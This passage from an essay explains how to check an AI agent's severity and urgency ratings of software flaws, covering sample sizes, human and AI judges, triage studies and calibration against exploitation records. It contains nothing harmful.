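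n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 1.282 × 0.4)² / 0.1² = 101.3, or 102 reports

The sceptic rejects the developer's statement if the judges find at least 16 of the 102 ratings too high. An agent with a true rate of 10% would fail this test 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% would fail it 89% of the time. Detecting a true rate of 15% rather than 20% takes 362 reports, because halving the difference from 10% nearly quadruples the number of reports needed. If three judges spend two hours each on every report, the smaller study takes 612 hours of judging and the larger one takes 2,172.

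Under-rating is rarer and needs a different calculation. If judges examine 300 Low-rated findings and none is High or worse, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true share of such errors among Low-rated findings is below 1%. The same result from 30 findings would only rule out a share above about 10%.

These figures are correct only if the judges are always right. If they wrongly lower 5% of correct ratings, an agent that over-rates 10% of the time will seem to over-rate nearly 15% of the time, and a fair developer could easily fail the test. One remedy is to mix in some reports that human specialists rated, without telling the judges which are which. If the judges lower 12% of the specialists' High ratings and 15% of the agent's, the agent appears to over-rate only slightly more often than the specialists do.

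### Outside experts, recipients and users

The recipient's view of the reasonable worst case is usually the best reference for severity, but researchers can learn more by asking different people about the parts they know best.

Outside experts are good at judging whether an attack is feasible and what an attacker could do next. But the developer may be their client, and they rarely know how a project's users set up its software. For the Temporal flaw, an expert could have confirmed that the server skipped a check, but would have had to ask operators how many of them run the internal frontend.

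Maintainers and manufacturers know what the product is supposed to do. The evidence that they play down their own faults is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other factors, software makers' scores relative to NVD's were about 1.2 points higher than those of other outside organisations. The comparison covers only flaws that the makers agreed to publish, so it can't show what they did with the rest. Bug bounty platforms disagreed with NVD unusually often about damage, and the researchers suggest that reporters may stress damage to earn a reward.

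People who depend on the product can say how common a dangerous setup is and how a failure would affect them. They disagree for good reasons, as the bank and the volunteer did, and most can't judge the code. Asking them about facts, such as whether their server accepts connections from the internet, makes more sense than averaging their severity ratings.

Keeping the experts' and maintainers' ratings separate also helps show where an agent goes wrong. An agent whose ratings match the experts' but are one level above the maintainers' has a different problem from one whose ratings are one level above both.

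### Using AI as the judge

Expert review takes hundreds of hours, so developers will be tempted to have another model judge instead. Three models might be as good as three people, but only if the models make different mistakes.

In *GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Sonnet 4.6*, Prins, Wijpkema and Mazlumoglu at HackerOne had the three models judge 38 pieces of code, some with a known vulnerability and some with the official fix. Two or more models shared 75% of the errors, and a majority vote barely helped. All three models judged one vulnerable piece of code safe because it contained a safety check that looked adequate but wasn't.

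The test was small, and each model was right at least 80% of the time, so the three models can't have made more than a couple of dozen errors in total. It tested whether they could tell if a flaw was real, not how severe it was, and newer models have since replaced all three. HackerOne also sells validation services, and it concludes that better tools matter more than the choice of model. But the models that Jafarikhah and colleagues tested on CVSS questions also tended to get the same flaws wrong.

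A model can also give different answers to the same input. Prins and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 label a genuine flaw "Fabricated" and then, given identical inputs, "Valid". *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, by the security company Tenable, reports up to 30% variation between runs in the number of findings and their severity rankings. Tenable doesn't explain how it calculated that figure, so the 30% can't be compared with the 43% of ratings that people changed after nine months.

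Repeating the rating shows which labels are unstable. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten runs of a small OpenAI model over the same candidate flaws in Pillow, an image library. All ten runs agreed 73% of the time on findings supported by several separate judgments within a run, and 16% of the time on findings supported by only one. These judgments were about whether a bug existed, but a developer could test severity the same way by having the agent rate each problem five times. Three Highs and two Mediums suggest a borderline case. Five Highs show only that the agent is consistent, since it may have missed the same precondition every time.

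AI judges are still useful when people check a sample of their work. Suppose an AI judge judges 30% of 2,000 findings to be over-rated. Human judges examine a random 200 and find 36% over-rated, while the AI judge's figure for those same 200 is 29%. The AI judge's figure is therefore 7 points too low, and the corrected estimate for all 2,000 is 37%. If the two sets of verdicts usually match, this estimate is more precise than one from the 200 human verdicts alone.

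### Urgency in emergency departments

Researchers have measured two kinds of error in how emergency department nurses rate patients' urgency. Over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent than they are, and under-triage means rating them as less urgent. Most American hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level I for patients who need immediate life-saving care to level V for those who can wait longest.

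*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared nurses' triage ratings with the care patients went on to receive, using 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian hospitals. A patient at level III counted as under-triaged if they later needed, for example, a ventilator. Patients at levels II and III counted as over-triaged if they used fewer than two types of resource, such as blood tests and scans. By these definitions, nurses over-triaged 28.9% of patients and under-triaged 3.3%.

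To validate the automatic method, pairs of clinicians reviewed 200 random records without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it 96% of the time, which supported using it to check millions of ratings.

The nurses' ratings identified only 66% of critically ill patients. The under-triage rate was still only 3.3% because most patients aren't critically ill, so there are few chances to make the worst mistake. An agent's developer could likewise report that only 3% of ratings were too low when the agent had missed a third of the serious problems. The over-triage figure can make ratings look worse than they were, because it relies on hindsight. A nurse who rushes a patient with chest pain to a doctor may have been right to do so even if the pain turns out to be indigestion.

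People seem to agree more when rating patients than when rating software flaws. In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 Swiss nurses rated 30 written cases and reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle many raters. *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, a review of studies of children's triage, reports weighted kappas from 0.67 to 0.84. Emergency staff share a scale and use it constantly, and written cases are tidier than real patients.

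Language models have done worse than this with real patients' records. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' ratings of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital with the physicians' ratings. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 in its instant mode to 0.47 for a DeepSeek model, and all seven tended to over-triage. Some of the gap arises because the physicians had seen the patients, while the models had only the notes. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

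A model that over-triages isn't necessarily cautious in its other judgments. When Nedos and colleagues asked which patients needed a hospital bed, GPT-5's thinking mode more often chose to send home patients whom the physicians admitted than to admit patients whom the physicians sent home. A developer therefore can't use the bias measured on one question to correct an agent's answers to another.

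Human raters don't always outperform models. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage ratings by nurses and two models with physicians' ratings for about 1,500 children. ChatGPT 4o agreed with the physicians 76% of the time, compared with 53% for the nurses and 47% for Grok 3. An agent that matched the nurses perfectly would have agreed with the physicians only 53% of the time, so its score would depend heavily on which group served as judges.

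Researchers have also started to measure the effects of under-triage. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* compares how long correctly rated patients and patients rated too low waited for tests and treatment for three life-threatening conditions. A software project could make the same comparison using the time to a fix, and a gas company could use the time until an engineer arrived.

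### Checking urgency against later attacks

Records of attacks can be used to check an agent's claims about software flaws, as patients' records were for the hospitals. The agent states the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within, say, 30 days of its publication, and someone checks the records when the 30 days are over. One such record is CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws.

Suppose an agent gave 100 flaws a 20% chance of being attacked and another 900 a 1% chance. If those forecasts were calibrated, we would expect about 20 attacked flaws in the first group and 9 in the second. According to the records, 11 and 8 were attacked. The forecasts for the second group look fine, but a calibrated agent would see 11 or fewer attacked flaws in the first group only about 1% of the time. The agent probably overstates the urgency of flaws it considers more likely to be attacked.

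Severity ratings can't replace these forecasts. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) cites an analysis of roughly 132,000 flaws that found no clear link between severity and the likelihood of exploitation. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS scores with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days, and found agreement no better than chance (kappa 0.00). The researchers first sorted both scores into broad bands, and since EPSS gives most flaws a very low probability, that alone would push kappa towards zero. Even without this effect, there is no reason for the scores to agree, because CVSS measures severity and EPSS estimates likelihood.

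EPSS is a good baseline for an agent's forecasts. A developer can record the agent's forecast and the EPSS score on the same day, wait 30 days and compare their Brier scores. If the agent does no better, it may as well report the EPSS score. EPSS covers only published flaws, so this comparison doesn't work for a flaw that the agent has just found and not disclosed. In that case, the agent has to make its forecast before publication, and the 30 days start when the flaw becomes public. Agreement with EPSS doesn't show that the agent is accurate, since EPSS is also a forecast and can be wrong.

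The attack records also miss some attacks, so an agent with accurate forecasts will appear to overstate the danger. Attackers are probably more likely to be caught when they use flaws in popular products that security companies watch closely. The developer should name the source and the cut-off date in advance, and repeat the count a few months later to see how many more attacks have been discovered.

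### What outsiders need to repeat the check

Only six of the 23 studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed earned full marks for reporting their results clearly and reproducibly. An agent's developer could do better by publishing:

- the number of findings with each label, including those it never reported
- how it drew the sample
- the model version, the instructions it received and the spread of its ratings over repeated runs
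- the answers behind each rating, such as "the attacker needs an account"
- every judge's separate rating, what the judge had seen by then and who paid them
- the cases that the judges couldn't settle
- dated urgency forecasts and the source for later attacks

Anthropic's ledger already covers some of this. The sealed record of a finding can include the ratings, the reproduction steps and a digital fingerprint of the demonstration. When an outside firm later changes its severity rating, Anthropic shows the new value next to the sealed one, and it leaves a mistaken advisory number visible with a line through it. The main things missing from the ledger are the unreported findings and a record of what the firms had read before they rated each flaw.

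Developers can prove that they didn't choose a flattering sample even though they can't publish details of unfixed flaws. For example, on Monday a developer publishes a numbered list of sealed records, one for each finding. On Tuesday it applies a rule announced in advance to that evening's national lottery numbers to choose which findings go to the judges. It can publish the totals as soon as the judging ends and unseal each record when its fix comes out. Anyone can then confirm that the lottery picked those findings, recalculate the weighted kappa, and send some of the same reports to their own judges.
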